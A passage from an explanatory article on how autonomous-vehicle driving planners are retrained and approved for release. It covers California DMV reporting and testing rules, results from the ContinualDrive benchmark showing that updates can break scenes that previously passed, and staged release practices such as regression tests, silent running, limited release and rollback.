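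Hard braking is easier to compare across companies because sensors can measure it. Companies must still judge what counts as a "system failure", which the regulations define as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably, including degraded performance. If a driver takes over because a fully working car has chosen a poor lane, the company may reasonably decide not to report it. As a result, outsiders may no longer see many of the takeovers that learning methods use.

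The new rules also require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a light vehicle can test without one. If nothing goes wrong in that distance, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the event rate of one every 17,000 miles. Human drivers had one reported crash every 526,000 miles in 2013, so the requirement can expose only frequent faults. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case must describe how the company tests its system and deals with failed tests.

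### Fixing one scene and breaking another

Retraining can fix some scenes and break others, as when direct imitation left Ren and colleagues' model with slightly more failures in cut-ins.

An average score can hide such changes. If an old planner passes 80 of 100 scenes and a new one passes 82, the new planner may have fixed two scenes and broken none, or fixed 12 and broken ten. In the second case, the vehicle is worse than before for passengers whose route includes one of those ten scenes.

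*Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a benchmark for this problem called ContinualDrive. It starts with a trained planner, which represents the one in service, and updates it on seven groups of recorded driving, one after another. Each group has a label, such as following a vehicle or waiting for pedestrians. The data are human driving from nuPlan rather than takeovers. The updated planner then drives 20-second scenes in closed loop, and the benchmark compares its results with the original planner's.

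The main experiments compare four update methods. *Full fine-tuning* continues to train every parameter. The second method adds small modules called *adapters* and trains only those, leaving the original network fixed. The other two methods also use adapters but are meant to preserve earlier learning. One replays 512 stored samples from each completed group. The other, *gradient projection*, removes the part of each training step that would most change how the adapters process earlier data.

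The table gives results for two planners on 56 scenes, after all seven updates in one order. Scores run from 0 to 1. "Lost" scenes are those the original planner passed and the updated one failed, and "gained" scenes are the reverse.

| Update method | PlanTF: score | Lost / gained | Diffusion Planner: score | Lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.528 | – | 0.823 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 |
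| Adapters | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 0.832 | 1 / 3 |

Across 24 runs with different orders and random seeds, no method measurably improved on the original planner in closed loop. The two small gains in the table are well within the margin of error, and they disappeared when Li and colleagues tested the same planners on 630 scenes. In that test, the original Diffusion Planner scored 0.851, compared with 0.820 after replay and 0.829 after projection. Training on all seven groups at once avoided much of the damage but produced no gain.

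### Tests that miss the damage

An open-loop test, which takes less computation than a closed-loop one, measures how far the planned path is from the path the human drove. The final PlanTF planner scored better than the original on this test in six of 12 runs, but worse on every closed-loop measure in all 12. A company that relied on the open-loop test would have released six worse planners. The test did detect the runs in which Diffusion Planner's driving collapsed.

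The usual measure of forgetting also did not detect the problem. It compares a planner's final score on each group with its score just after training on that group. For PlanTF, the difference between these scores was close to zero (−0.007), yet the final planner scored 0.135 below the original. Most of the loss occurred before the planner finished training on each group. None of the methods replayed data from the original planner's training, which may be one reason they failed to protect its skills.

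The order of updates mattered more than the random seed. For Diffusion Planner with plain adapters, one group labelled "stationary" caused most of the damage. The final score was 0.318 when that group came last, and 0.776 when it came first and later updates repaired much of the damage. In either order, a company that released every update would have put the damaged planner on the road, so the worst intermediate version matters as well as the final one.

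Some changes between versions are noise. An average PlanTF update changed the result in more than a quarter of the scenes outside the group it trained on, but two training runs with different seeds also gave different results in 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes. A test on 56 scenes can reliably detect only score changes of at least about 0.14 to 0.17, so the main experiments could have missed a modest improvement.

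The results also depend on one training recipe. Li and colleagues always kept the last version of each update, whereas a company would probably try several settings and keep the best. Ren and colleagues used a different method and did improve their model on difficult takeover scenes. ContinualDrive is strong evidence that an update needs to be checked against the version in service, but not that updates generally make planners worse.

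### Approving an update

A developer can order the checks so that a bad update fails before it controls a vehicle. The retrained policy first drives reconstructed takeover scenes that it has not trained on. Holding back whole places and dates works best, because two recordings from the same junction are almost the same test. Ren and colleagues published an example of this step with 587 scenes from held-out logs.

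Regression tests then check that the retrained policy can still do what the current version can. ContinualDrive provides the best evidence for this step. Li and colleagues recommend that developers base the release decision on closed-loop results, count newly failed scenes alongside the average score, and keep one group of scenes out of the updates. A severe new failure, such as running a red light, should block the release regardless of the average score. Passing 300 tests without a failure gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, and only for scenes like the ones tested.

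The remaining steps, silent running, limited release and rollback, are based more on company practice. In silent running, the new policy receives live sensor data and plans a path, but the current policy or a person drives. Engineers then examine the moments when the plans differ. This exposes the new policy to real traffic without giving it control, but engineers can't observe what would have happened if the vehicle had followed its plan. Silent running is in effect an open-loop test, so it can probably reveal a collapse in performance but not confirm an improvement.

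In a limited release, a few supervised vehicles drive with the new policy while others keep the old one. The release can also serve as the trial described above. If 50 vehicles each drive 200 km a day, they cover 300,000 km in a month. If no serious event occurs in that month, the upper bound on the rate of such events is one per 100,000 km, so the release can easily miss rarer faults.

The developer therefore also needs a way to restore the previous version quickly. Gao and colleagues distinguish between releasing a new set of parameters and activating it on a robot, and keeping these steps separate makes rollback easier. Engineers should decide in advance what triggers a rollback, for example a certain number of hard-braking events, because explaining away each incident is tempting once the new version is in use. Rollback also has a statistical advantage, since all the kilometres the old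 version drove earlier are evidence about the version now back in use.

Regulators can impose something similar. Until April 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and when the robotaxi company Cruise had a series of incidents in August 2023, it halved its fleet by voluntary agreement. The DMV can now restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or hours. In November it barred Waymo's vehicles from state freeways as an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

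To have such a restriction lifted, a company has to submit data on how it corrected the problem. While its cars are barred from those freeways, much of that data will presumably have to come from simulation, test tracks or other states.
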